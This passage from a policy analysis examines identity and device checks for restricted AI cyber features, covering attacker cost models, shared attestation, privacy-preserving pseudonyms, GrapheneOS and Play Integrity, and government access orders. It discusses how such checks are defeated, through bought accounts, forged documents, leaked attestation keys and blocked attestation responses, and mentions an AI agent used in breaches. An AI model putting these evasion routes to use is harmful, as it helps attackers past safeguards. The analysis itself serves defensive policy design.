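| Better document checks | $350, bought account | $15,000, paid person |
| Key tied to a phone | $600, bought account | $12,250, forgery |
| Closer monitoring | $550, bought account | $20,000, paid person |
| All three | $800, bought account | $20,250, paid person |

Better document checks have no effect on the amateur, who would not forge documents anyway. The phone requirement raises the amateur's cost by about 70% and the team's by 2%. Monitoring is the only control that substantially raises both costs by itself, because the team's cost comes mainly from the risk of exposure, not the price of equipment.

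Whether an attacker gives up depends on what the access is worth to them. If it is worth $500 to the amateur, either the phone key or the monitoring would be enough to deter them. A team that values it at $1 million would pay the price in every row. The results also depend on the assumed losses. If the team stood to lose only $10,000 from exposure, it would buy an account as the amateur does, for $2,150 in total. A downloadable model that did the job for $400 would cap the amateur's cost at $400, whatever controls the provider added.

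The table doesn't show that the phone requirement costs honest testers almost nothing, because they already own phones, while a seller has to deliver a phone with each account or keep it and relay the buyer's requests. Simpler identity checks are also cheap for the company that runs them. Ofcom put the median cost of an age check at about £0.06, and no service in its sample paid more than £0.30. Checking a testing firm's certificates and clients takes a person's time and costs far more.

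Device costs matter most to attackers who need many accounts. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need $5 million worth of phones at $250 each, so it has a strong reason to look for a compromised attestation key, which could imitate any number of phones. If such a key cost $50,000, that would be $2.50 per account. An attacker who needs only one account would do better to buy a second-hand phone. A provider that requires attestation should therefore expect leaked keys to be used in mass fraud, where unusual volume also makes them easier to detect.

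### When many services rely on the same check

Suppose five providers each run their own checks, and defeating them costs at least $500, $800, $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000. An attacker who needs only one capable model, from any provider, pays $500, the cost of defeating the weakest check. An attacker who wants all five pays $5,800. If the providers instead rely on a shared check that costs $10,000 to defeat, both attackers pay more.

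The comparison changes once somebody defeats the shared check, because they can sell the method. If 1,000 buyers split the $10,000, each pays $10 and can use the method at all five providers. Banks and other services that rely on the same check are also exposed.

| Design | What one flaw exposes | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-provider check | One provider, or several if they hire the same vendor | The provider or its vendor |
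| Platform signal or device attestation | Every service that relies on that platform vendor | The platform vendor |
| Wallet credential | Every service that trusts the issuer or the wallet | The issuer or the wallet's maker |

The main advantage of a shared system after a failure is that it can be repaired in one place. When Google revokes a leaked key, every service that checks the revocation list is protected. Until then, all of them are exposed and none can fix the fault. Google usually takes several days, which would be a long time for a provider whose model can write an exploit overnight. Separate checks fail more often, but each failure affects only one provider's users and features, and that provider can close its restricted feature at once. Anthropic and OpenAI are less independent of each other because both rely on Persona.

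A shared service can also be shut down, as Google did with SafetyNet in January 2025. Three months later, MacDonald and Herwig found that 76% of the banking apps that referred to SafetyNet or its replacement, Play Integrity, still referred only to SafetyNet, as did 85% of the government apps. They infer that these apps either never used the check for anything essential or were built to carry on when no answer came back. The second design is convenient for users, but it lets an attacker pass the check by blocking the answer. They also found that most references to Play Integrity came solely from other companies' code inside the app, so a developer may depend on the service without having chosen it.

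A provider could limit this risk by deciding in advance what happens when the shared check returns no result. It makes sense to let users continue with ordinary chat, but for exploit work the provider could fall back on its own evidence, such as a physical security key and the account's history, and close the feature to anyone who has neither.

### Friction, and the people it doesn't stop

Defenders of these checks reply that a check can be worth having even if it does not stop everyone. They argue that most people who might misuse a restricted feature are unskilled and will give up at a small obstacle, while the rest leave records that help investigators later.

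The age-check data support the first half of this argument. Among the UK children that Ofcom tracked, 87% of visits to pornography services lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check. Among the five children who visited such sites both before and after the rules, combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. When BMG Research asked children who had got round a check what would put them off, the most common answers were harder checks (44%) and two consequences of getting caught, a permanent ban (40%) and having their parents told (39%).

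The average user is a poor guide to the dangerous one. In Ofcom's tracking study, one child accounted for more than half of all the time the children spent on pornography services, and Ofcom had to analyse that child separately. For an age limit, this is a partial success, since most children still saw less. Harm from cyberattacks is similarly concentrated, and the heaviest user may cause nearly all of it. The attacker behind the South Korean breaches was relatively unskilled and still found a route that no American provider's check covered. A check that turns away 95 of 100 curious amateurs may reduce attacks by much less than 95%, because the five who persist are likely to be the ones who seriously intended to attack.

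Friction is therefore most justified where amateurs could do serious damage on impulse and no easy substitute exists. Those conditions fit the first months after a provider releases a new capability better than the years that follow.

The second half of the argument, about tracing, is weaker against the most common evasions. Investigators can't trace a forged passport to a real person, and a bought account leads them to the person who sold their name, who may have met the buyer's agent once in a village and know nothing more. Even so, that person can describe the agent, and a dealer who verifies dozens of people is likely to reuse a phone, a payment account or a network address. Device evidence doesn't reveal anyone's name, but it may show that 30 supposedly unrelated customers enrolled from the same phone.

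## Privacy, tracing and bans

To trace misuse, somebody has to keep records of who passed a check and what they did afterwards. Those records also put honest users' privacy at risk, because hackers can steal the records and courts can demand them. The design of the check determines how much the freelance tester reveals, and to whom.

### Who learns what

| Party | Per-provider check | Operating-system signal | Wallet credential |
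|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The result, the applicant's name and work, and sometimes access to the document images | The signal, such as "accredited tester" | The facts the tester approves |
| Verification vendor | The document, the selfie and which provider asked for them | Nothing, unless the platform vendor hires one | Nothing at the time of use, though the issuer may have hired one earlier |
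| Platform vendor | Which AI apps the tester installed from its store | The fact itself, and which provider asked for it | That the phone holds a wallet, and more if the vendor also signs the credential |
| Credential issuer | Nothing | Nothing, unless the platform vendor checks the fact with one | Who holds the credential, but normally not where they use it |

In all three designs, the provider also sees the tester's requests and network address, and usually the payment details. A better identity check therefore reduces what others learn about the tester but doesn't make them anonymous.

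The operating-system signal would reveal to Apple or Google, which already have a great deal of information, that a customer does security work and which AI company asked. Device attestation alone reveals less, though Google takes part in every Play Integrity verdict, while Apple certifies an app's key only once.

### Two checks at one company

Anthropic checks some ordinary Claude users through two vendors, which keep very different amounts of data. Yoti checks ages and Persona checks identities (Elad, 2026, *Anthropic Introduces Age Checks and ID Verification for Claude*).

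Anthropic may ask for an age check if an existing user appears to be under 18. The user can take a selfie for software to estimate their age, scan a passport or driving licence, or present an over-18 credential from Yoti's app. Anthropic needs only a pass or a fail. According to Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025), the company deletes each face image as soon as it has estimated the person's age, and it has not trained its model to recognise faces. Yoti's *Age assurance the facts* (2025) claims more broadly that age checks do not keep users' personal information. Yoti is a vendor making this claim for the whole industry, however, and the Australian Government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* lists over-retention of biometric data among the risks of estimating age.

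Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the clause that Anthropic added to its privacy policy in July 2026. Depending on how a user's identity is checked, Anthropic may collect an image of the document, the ID number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements for matching faces). Persona holds these images, and Anthropic can consult them. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, so a tester's passport can be used for more than the tester's own application.

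Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its spokesperson did not tell TechCrunch when Persona deletes them, the Miami Herald reports. Short retention is possible with Persona, as two other customers show. Roblox says it deletes user images immediately after processing, and in a test at Discord, Persona could keep the information for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

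Facial templates also bring legal duties. PPC Land notes that EU data protection law gives them special protection and that Illinois has a biometric privacy law. Anthropic relies partly on the user's consent, but the lawyer Tanya Chib objects that consent is valid in the EU only if people can refuse without detriment. A tester who refuses loses access to the restricted feature. A wallet that reads a card's chip and asks for a PIN would avoid much of this problem, because the provider would not need to measure anyone's face.

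The check also affects testers more than the public. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson described ID requests to ordinary users as a way for a small number of people with flagged accounts to appeal. Every individual applicant to the cyber programme, however, must verify their identity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to consumer accounts, so the commercial terms apply instead to a tester who applies through a developer account.

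### Stolen identity documents

Discord disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Cyber Daily reports that a vendor had used the photos to review age appeals, and that the malware research group vx-underground put the number of photos at 2,185,151. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, explains that these users were appealing automated estimates that had wrongly marked them as possible minors. The check needed only a selfie from most people, but it led to stored identity documents for those it misjudged. Providers that adopt a more private check need to design the appeal process with the same care.

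A much larger theft involved IDs that businesses had scanned in person. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks visitors' documents for customers such as car rental firms and entertainment venues, and stored the scans in its cloud. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the hackers had access from at least 1 April to 2 September 2026. IDScan learned of the breach around 1 September from sources including the FBI. It estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected, and a later filing lists 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*).

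The hackers advertised 153 million records, about 12 times as many. Repeat scans of the same people could explain part of the gap, but IDScan has not seen the full set because the hackers wanted payment for it. *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company faced four proposed class actions by 7 September.

The stolen scans included ultraviolet and infrared images, which could help criminals forge documents that pass another company's check. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, adds that the journalist Brian Krebs has found more than two dozen verification companies that store scanned IDs, often by default. Their customers often have to pay extra to prevent this storage.

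The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that roughly 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a US government-authorised system. The files' contents remain unclear, so this is not evidence that any passports leaked.

Kolas argues that AI makes all such stores more dangerous, because it lets attackers with little skill break into badly protected databases. Six members of Congress made a similar point to identity verification companies on 23 November. Kolas cites an IBM study in which a quarter of malicious breaches involved AI, but this figure does not show how many would have failed without it. The attacks on South Korean financial firms are better evidence, because the attacker's AI agent got into neglected side systems. An old archive of ID scans could easily be such a system.

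AI providers check passports because their models can help people break into computers, but the checks create another database for hackers to target. Verification companies can reduce this risk by using the same models to find their own security flaws, but deleting the records removes the need to protect them.

A provider could delete the picture of a passport and still recognise the passport later by storing H(key, passport number), where H is a hash function and the key stays in separate secure hardware. If the hash used no key, a thief could hash all 10^9 possible nine-digit passport numbers within minutes and recover the originals. However, a renewed passport usually has a new number, and once the selfies are deleted, a vendor can no longer notice that the same face appears in applications under 30 names.

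### Why a restricted feature needs a longer memory

An age limit can work with an anonymous proof of age and no stored record. Once a website has confirmed that a visitor is over 18, it has no reason to find that visitor again. If a teenager gets through, the main danger is to the teenager, and the site can do little about it afterwards.

The main danger from a restricted AI feature comes after the identity check, when an approved tester might switch from legitimate work to attacking a hospital's network. An anonymous yes-or-no proof of eligibility doesn't help the provider notice this change or recognise the same person in a new account. Providers therefore require users to accept data retention as a condition of access.

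The retained requests are sensitive too. They may contain a client's source code or an unfixed flaw, so a thief might value them more than the tester's passport. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control. A freelancer's requests would stay with Anthropic.

Anthropic already detaches users' IDs from conversations that its systems flag as possible violations, but it can restore the link to enforce its rules, according to PPC Land. This limits what an employee sees while reviewing the text. It doesn't stop Anthropic, or anyone who steals both the IDs and the conversations, from identifying users.

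### One pseudonym for each provider

A middle course would let the provider recognise a person without ever holding the name. The tester's wallet would compute a pseudonym, or nym, with a hash function:

nym = H(secret, provider)

The secret is a long random number in the wallet, and "provider" is the provider's registered name. The tester would use it like this:

1. An issuer checks the tester's identity, confirms that the tester has no earlier credential of this kind, and signs a credential that contains the secret in hidden form.
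2. When the tester applies to a provider, the wallet computes the pseudonym.
3. The wallet sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that it computed the hash correctly.
4. The provider checks the proof and stores the pseudonym with the account.
5. If the provider later bans the tester, it adds the pseudonym to a blocklist and compares every new applicant with the list.

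With invented and shortened values, two providers might see this:

| Who applies | Where | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | Provider A | 7c1e… |
| The tester again, with a new email address | Provider A | 7c1e… |
| The tester | Provider B | b94a… |
| A different tester | Provider A | 20d8… |

The secret and the provider's name are the same in the second row as in the first, so the hash is the same and a ban still works. The different hash in the third row protects the tester's privacy. To discover that 7c1e… and b94a… belong to one person, the two providers would have to guess the secret, which is too long to guess, like the salts in a credential. A passport number would be a poor secret because the providers could try every possible number.

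A ban lasts only as long as the banned user cannot get a second secret. A person with two nationalities might obtain a wallet from each country and so have two pseudonyms at every provider. If the issuer gives the owner of a new phone a new secret, a banned user can escape the ban by reporting the old phone lost. If the owner can instead restore the old secret, somebody has to keep a backup of it safely.

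The wallet must also take the provider's name from an official register. Otherwise provider B could claim to be provider A, obtain the tester's pseudonym for provider A, and link the tester's two accounts.

### What the pseudonym gives up

Separate pseudonyms prevent providers from sharing bans by exchanging blocklists, because provider B would find no match in its records for the pseudonyms on provider A's list. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues propose therefore needs an identifier common to all providers.

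One way to let a ban apply at every provider is for all of them to use the same label, such as "restricted cyber features", as the second input. The tester would then have one pseudonym everywhere, but any two providers could also work out which customers they share.

The wallet could reveal less by proving to provider B that the tester's pseudonym at provider A is not on A's blocklist, without showing the pseudonym. In simple versions of this method, the computation grows with the length of the list. That might be acceptable for a few thousand people banned from restricted features, but not for the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year. Either method would also spread mistaken bans, as any shared list would.

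Tracing is harder to recover. If somebody used the tester's account to attack a hospital, the provider could give the police the requests and the pseudonym, but not a name. Someone else has to be able to link the pseudonym to a name, and there are two main ways to arrange that.

The first is a sealed name. At enrolment, the wallet encrypts the tester's name so that only an independent body can read it, and proves that the encrypted name matches the one in the credential. The provider stores the encrypted name but cannot read it. If a court orders it, the body decrypts that one name. The key could be split among three institutions so that decryption requires any two of them, which would stop a single corrupt official from decrypting names.

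The second way is for the issuer to keep a copy of every secret. To trace a pseudonym, it hashes each holder's secret with the provider's name until the result matches the pseudonym. With 500,000 holders, this takes an ordinary computer about a second. This method is simpler, but the issuer could also trace holders without a court order whenever it obtained a provider's list of pseudonyms.

| Design | Can the provider recognise a banned person? | Can other providers apply the ban? | Can investigators get a name? |
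|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous yes-or-no proof | No | No | No |
| Separate pseudonyms | Yes | Only with an extra proof from the wallet | No |
| Separate pseudonyms and a sealed name | Yes | Only with an extra proof from the wallet | Yes, if the key holders agree |
| One pseudonym for all providers | Yes | Yes | Only with a sealed name |
| Passport record | Usually, until the person uses another document | Yes, if the companies may share it | Yes |

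The sealed name seems the best fit for individual testers. A hacker who broke into the provider would find pseudonyms and unreadable text instead of passports, while the police would still have a lawful way to get a name. But someone has to decide which governments' orders to follow. The tester might be in Germany, the provider in the US and the victim in South Korea, and a body that followed every government's orders would offer dissidents little protection. The sealed name would also identify the wrong person if the attacker had bought the account from someone else.

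Anthropic and OpenAI could not adopt the technique soon, because neither accepts digital credentials. It also offers little to companies, because a testing firm's name and clients are part of the evidence that the firm deserves access.

### Other ways to link a person

A pseudonymous credential doesn't hide identifying information that the tester gives the provider in other ways. If the tester pays by card, or sends a link to a bug bounty profile to speed up the review, the provider can probably identify them. To stay pseudonymous, the tester would need a credential that also proved their accreditation, and a way to pay without revealing a name.

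An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the operating system, IP address, and device or advertising identifiers among the data that a user's device or browser sends automatically. Two providers that pooled such data could often match their customers without using the pseudonyms. Attestation need not make matching easier, because a phone can make a separate key for each app. But Android's optional attestation of the serial number would help them do so, since every provider that received it would see the same number.

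Providers can't simply stop collecting these traces, because these can help identify abuse. Anthropic, for example, used network addresses and shared payment methods to find the accounts that were copying Claude. A reasonable compromise would be to delete technical data after a fixed period and share it with another provider only when investigating particular accounts.

An issuer and a provider that pool their records can use the signature on a single-use credential to match a name to an account, and so can a hacker who steals both logs. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the signature out of the provider's log, but timing can still identify the tester. If a certification body issues one credential at 14:02 and the provider receives a proof at 14:03, someone with both logs can easily guess that they belong to the same person. Wallets can reduce this risk by fetching credentials in advance, but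 this works less well for credentials that expire after a few days.

### People the checks shut out

Each design excludes different honest people.

| What the applicant lacks | Per-provider check | Operating-system signal | Wallet credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted identity document | Excluded | Depends on what the platform vendor requires | Usually excluded, because the issuer needs one |
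| A camera | Excluded if the provider asks for a photo or selfie | Usually unaffected | Depends on the wallet; Germany's reads the card's chip |
| A supported phone | Often unaffected, if another phone or computer has a camera | Excluded, unless a computer can send the signal | Usually excluded |

Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs, which excludes even some people whom a government recognises, such as a refugee with only a paper permit. Its general identity check accepts a computer's webcam, but individuals who apply to the cyber programme are told to have a phone with a camera ready.

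*Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, found that every way of establishing age has problems with accuracy or availability, and that many of the most private methods are not widely available. It recommends offering several methods and letting users choose the more private one where they can. Providers of restricted features could do the same, but each additional method gives attackers another way in, so the alternatives would have to be equally hard to cheat. A live interview and a sponsor who knows the person and vouches for them might be enough for a tester without identity documents. This would take staff time, but probably few applicants would need it.

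Some people who have identity documents have good reasons not to show them. Many security researchers publish under a handle, and a company embarrassed by a flaw may threaten to sue the person who found it. If the researcher used a restricted model to confirm the flaw, the provider would have their name, a passport record and the full conversation. Anthropic shares identity data when valid legal process requires it, and the earlier version of its policy also allows disclosure in connection with disputes and litigation. Researchers investigating a government's spyware face a greater risk, because that government may demand the data itself.

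A researcher who wants to avoid this can use the general models, which refuse much exploit work, or run an open-weight model, some months behind the best, on their own machine. Providers could narrow this gap by matching the proof of identity they require to the task. Checking whether a published exploit still works could require only a pseudonym, an accreditation and close monitoring, while writing a new exploit could require a name that investigators can recover. But researchers would then have to trust the people who can recover their names, and someone investigating their own government may prefer the older open-weight model.

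## Who decides which devices and people are trusted

Somebody who can refuse a researcher access has more power over them than somebody who can recover their name, and needs no court order to use it. If a provider combined device, wallet and eligibility checks, three parties could each refuse the researcher access, and a government could influence all three.

| Decision | Who makes it | Why an honest tester might fail | Way round a refusal |
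|---|---|---|---|
| Does the device pass? | Platform vendor | The phone runs an alternative operating system or no longer gets updates | Another phone |
| Does the person get a credential? | Issuer | The tester has no accepted document, or the issuer withdrew the credential | Another issuer, if the provider accepts it |
| May the person use the feature? | Provider | Too little evidence of experience, or a mistaken ban | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
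| Does the law allow access? | Government | The tester has the wrong nationality, or policy changes | A court, or a provider in another country |

The longest public argument has been over which devices to trust, because European governments have been building that decision into identity apps that citizens may eventually need for public services.

### Play Integrity and the EU's age app

In July 2025 the European Commission published an early version of its age verification app as open-source code. The notes for the Android version listed Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest as planned checks. Sylvia van Os, who develops the card app Catima, argued in a discussion titled *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* that the plan would deepen the EU's dependence on American companies.

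Honest people would also have failed the check. Someone who compiled the public code themselves would have failed because their copy had not come from Google's store, according to PPC Land's *EU age verification app faces criticism over Google dependency*. People who use GrapheneOS, a version of Android that adds security protections and leaves out Google's services, would have failed too. Daniel Micay, a security researcher who develops GrapheneOS, argued that Android's own hardware attestation was stronger than Play Integrity and worked with alternative operating systems, according to heise's *Too much Google*.

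Scytales, the company developing the app, replied that Play Integrity was only one way to verify a phone and that hardware attestation would probably be another (Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won’t depend on Google, Apple*). The developers then removed the reference to Play Integrity, recommended an independent security standard, and wrote that compliance should not depend on particular Google or Apple interfaces. Some critics wanted an explicit ban on Play Integrity but did not get one.

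The developers had a good reason to want some check of this kind. Yivi's *How do we know a wallet app is genuine* describes how an altered copy of the app in the EU system could submit a false birth date and still receive a valid proof of age. Privacy advocates had cited Yivi's Dutch identity wallet as evidence that Europe could manage without Google, so Yivi's support for attestation is not a defence of Google's version.

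In 2026 the argument moved from Play Integrity to hardware-bound attestation. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that a maintainer called this a requirement the project could not simply drop. Linux users can still scan a website's QR code with a supported phone, but Linux itself has no wallet.

The official documents give developers mixed instructions about Google:

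- EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Production Hardening* (2026) tells them to evaluate Play Integrity and document their decision. It warns that aggressive blocking can exclude legitimate users.
- ageverification.dev's *Going to Production* tells them to add device checks whenever the app obtains proofs. It gives hardware attestation as an example, then names Play Integrity and App Attest.
- EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model* calls Play Integrity one example of a suitable check, but later includes its set-up in a table of mandatory duties.

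A country that follows the first document could reasonably avoid Google, while one that follows the table in the third may conclude that it has to rely on Google. National wallets already differ in this way. Waag, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, reports that the Netherlands and Italy use Play Integrity unconditionally. Germany's guidelines also require Play Integrity verdicts.

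The Dutch position may change. Aerdts (2026), a state secretary, told parliament in July that the government does not aim to require a Google account or Apple ID for its wallet. According to Aerdts, developers had built the protections for the largest groups of users first, and would add others before launch if they could do so safely. Aerdts conceded that the wallet cannot stop Google or Apple from blocking a user.

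The dispute could soon affect ordinary users of AI. The EU's proposed Kids Act would extend age checks to AI services, as Burt reported, so a GrapheneOS user might need a phone that the checks accept to prove their age to a chatbot.

### Checking the hardware directly

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, planned to use Play Integrity in its identity wallet and then changed its mind. The Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025) explains that the service might collect additional data, make the government dependent on Google and exclude people without Google's services. The Swiss design replaces it with four checks on Android phones:

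1. The bootloader is locked, and the operating system has either the manufacturer's signature or another signature whose fingerprint the government trusts.
2. The operating system and its security updates are recent enough.
3. The hardware's certificates are valid and unrevoked, and the wallet's key is in secure hardware.
4. The app has the Swiss government's signature.

The first check lets in alternative operating systems. A phone with GrapheneOS reports its boot state as "self-signed". Its secure hardware also reports the fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system, and a server can check that fingerprint against a list it accepts.

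GrapheneOS publishes such a list for its own system. It has 21 fingerprints, one for each supported model, and all the models are Google Pixel devices. The list is a signed file with a timestamp, so a server can reject both a forged copy and an old one.

Suppose an AI provider adopts the Swiss checks for its Android app in December 2026, accepts GrapheneOS's keys, and requires updates from the past year. The app is genuine and the certificates are valid in every case below.

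| Phone | Boot state | Last update | Best Play Integrity label | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's system, up to date | Verified | November 2026 | Strong | Accept |
| Manufacturer's system, no longer updated | Verified | March 2024 | Device | Refuse |
| GrapheneOS, up to date | Self-signed, key on the list | November 2026 | Basic | Accept |
| System that the owner compiled and signed | Self-signed, unknown key | November 2026 | Basic | Refuse |
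| Unlocked bootloader | Unverified | November 2026 | Basic | Refuse |

The second and third rows support GrapheneOS's complaint. A provider that requires Google's device label would admit a phone that has gone more than two years without security fixes and reject one that has last month's fixes. Requiring the strong label would exclude the unpatched phone, but it would also exclude GrapheneOS.

Direct checking reduces Google's role without ending it. On phones with Google Play services, Google would still vouch for the hardware through its root key and revocation list, while the provider decided which operating systems to accept. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* recommends comparing methods partly on who sets that policy and whether another company takes part in each request, and direct checking does better on both.

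Using hardware attestation instead of Play Integrity also gives up some information. According to BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, part of the German wallet's design, Play Integrity provides signals that hardware attestation lacks, including Google's private data on compromised devices and signs of bots or deceptive screen overlays. The document adds that hardware attestation needs extra protection against signing keys whose leak is not publicly known.

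GrapheneOS proposes a partial remedy called pinning. The server stores a phone's keys at enrolment and afterwards accepts evidence only from that phone, so an attacker cannot take over the account with a key leaked from another phone. This suits restricted features, where a provider would want to tie an identity check to one device anyway. Pinning does not help if the attacker used a leaked key at enrolment.

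Some cheap phones have faulty attestation hardware and would fail a direct check. GrapheneOS suggests accepting either method for those phones. That would widen access, but it would also let an attacker choose the easier test.

Somebody must also decide which alternative systems belong on the list. The phone maker Volla has built a shared service for this using Android's hardware attestation, and GrapheneOS objects that it would let Volla decide which systems pass. An AI provider that kept its own list would have the same power, though only over its own users.

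### When the certifier also sells AI

Google sells the Gemini models, which compete with Claude and ChatGPT, and also decides which of the Android phones running those apps count as trusted. If Anthropic required the strong label for cyber work in its Android app, a change in Google's rules could change who may use Claude for that work. Google's 2025 rule on recent updates had a sound security purpose, but a provider that required the label would have had to lose customers or lower its own standard, on a date Google chose.

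Google would also learn something about demand, because it could see roughly how often Anthropic's app requested a verdict, though not what the customer asked Claude. Microsoft is in a similar position on PCs, since it sells AI products and runs a service that checks Windows machines.

Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes a harsher view from GrapheneOS, which argues that these systems exist to exclude hardware and software that Apple or Google has not approved. That motive is hard to prove, because the tests that come with a Google licence give app developers a known baseline, and developers have good reason to be wary of systems nobody has tested. Whatever Google's motives, Play Integrity gives a competitor's well-maintained system the same label as a phone with an unlocked bootloader, so a provider that relies on the label cannot treat them differently.

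Apple gives providers less choice than Android does. Android hardware can report that a device runs an alternative operating system, while App Attest recognises only apps on Apple's operating systems. A provider that disagreed with Apple's decisions about iPhones could only stop using App Attest or send its customers to a browser.

### What the Digital Markets Act covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It covers Android, Google Play, iOS and Apple's App Store. Three of its duties bear on attestation:

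- A gatekeeper may not make businesses on its platform use its own identification service.
- It must let people install apps and app stores from elsewhere.
- It must give other companies' services and hardware access to the same features of the operating system that its own products use.

The Act lets a gatekeeper protect the security of its system, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

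It is less clear than Waag claims that Play Integrity is a violation, because Google does not force anyone to use it. The Dutch government chose to use it, as an AI provider would. Play Integrity also assesses phones and apps, so it fits poorly under a rule about identifying people. That rule would matter more if Google offered a signal such as "accredited tester" and made AI apps on Android accept it.

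Critics have a better argument under the duty to allow apps from outside Google Play, because the app verdict favours copies that Google Play distributes. If Google defended this preference as a security measure, Switzerland's four checks would be useful evidence that a less restrictive method can work.

No regulator or court has ruled on these arguments. Waag's claim is its own view, and the Commission has not announced a case about Play Integrity. GrapheneOS said in March 2026 that it had raised the matter with the Commission several times without result. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings about giving competing AI services the Android features that Gemini uses. These address the wider conflict of interest but not attestation. The Commission is also in an awkward position because it both enforces the Act and leads the age verification project whose documents list Play Integrity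 among developers' duties.

### A few companies choosing the researchers

If Apple and Google have no part in the decision, it falls to the AI providers, who already have considerable power over security research. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which firms can use the strongest tools, and an approved firm can offer clients faster and deeper tests than a competitor still waiting for review.

Providers also have conflicts of interest. A researcher might want to use Claude to find flaws in Anthropic's software or test the company's public safety claims. Refusing that researcher could protect Anthropic from embarrassment, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had refused out of caution. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has refused anyone to avoid embarrassment, but neither company has an outside body that could check.

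RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, accepts that there are sound reasons for tiered access and for vetting experts, but it objects that each company sets its own tiers without shared standards or a clear remedy for people who are denied access. It adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received.

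Competition between providers limits this power, since a tester whom Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. It helps freelancers less, because both companies keep individuals at their lowest access level. A platform vendor's verdict reaches further than a provider's, because one failed check can count against a phone in every app that uses the verdict.

### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The order came three days after Fable 5's release, and RUSI attributes it to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to avoid the difficulties of cutting off only foreign nationals. Access later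 returned.

One drawback of good identity checks is that they can make an order like this one easier to obey and probably easier to keep in force. A provider that does not know its customers' nationalities cannot exclude only the foreign ones, so the order also cut off Americans, who could complain to their own government. If every customer had shown a passport, Anthropic could have kept the Americans connected.

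Credentials that reveal less about their holders would not prevent this. A wallet could prove that its holder is a US citizen without giving a name, and a provider could use that proof to refuse everyone else. Zero-knowledge proofs hide who the tester is, but they don't limit which facts a government may require.

Governments can also use the other checks. California and Texas already regulate what operating systems and app stores ask their users. A government that issues an identity wallet can refuse or withdraw a credential, which would be an effective way to stop a researcher who was investigating that government.

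An executive order issued ten days before the directive asks companies to give the US government access to certain models before any other partner, for up to 30 days by RUSI's account. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, but RUSI points out that the directive showed what the government could command. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are in the published text of the AI Act. A company or a foreign customer can read those rules and challenge how the Office applies them.

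RUSI argues that shared standards would help companies resist pressure, because each company now negotiates alone. That is plausible for a company that wants to resist. But shared standards could also make it easier for a government to capture the rules, because there would be one set instead of several. RUSI also warns that the White House and the AI companies might write the standards in private. Anthropic already reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the US government, and the officials' role in those reviews has not been published.

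### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations and letting the government block dangerous models. It mentions no requirement that providers check who their users are.

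The proposals could still affect users indirectly. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a regulator might make approval depend on how the company vets its customers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This applies more naturally to harm an agent causes by mistake than to an attack a customer deliberately requests, so it would give providers only a weak reason to vet customers more carefully.

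All three would place the regulator in the department that sent the June letter. A statute could at least set out when the department may block a model and how a company can object. It would not help a freelancer whom a provider refused, unless it also covered decisions about customers.

### Limits on the gatekeepers

Several safeguards could make these decisions easier to challenge, and each of them restrains a different party.

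| Safeguard | Whose power it limits | Where something like it exists | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several accepted roots and boot keys | Platform vendor | Switzerland's design for Android | Somebody must assess each new system, and iPhones offer no equivalent |
| Published criteria | Provider and government | Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access | Criminals can prepare evidence to match the list |
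| Appeal | All of them | Planned for the EU's trust lists | Too slow an appeal is of little use during a short job |
| Independent trust lists | Platform vendor and issuer | Only in part: the EU's lists, which the Commission keeps | Whoever keeps the list becomes a gatekeeper |
| Public issuers | Private issuers and verification vendors | National identity wallets | The state can refuse or withdraw a credential |

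The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) creates two public lists, one of organisations that may issue proofs of age and one of recognised apps. Public and private bodies can apply to join either list. The Commission monitors whether the listed organisations and apps still meet the requirements and removes those that don't.

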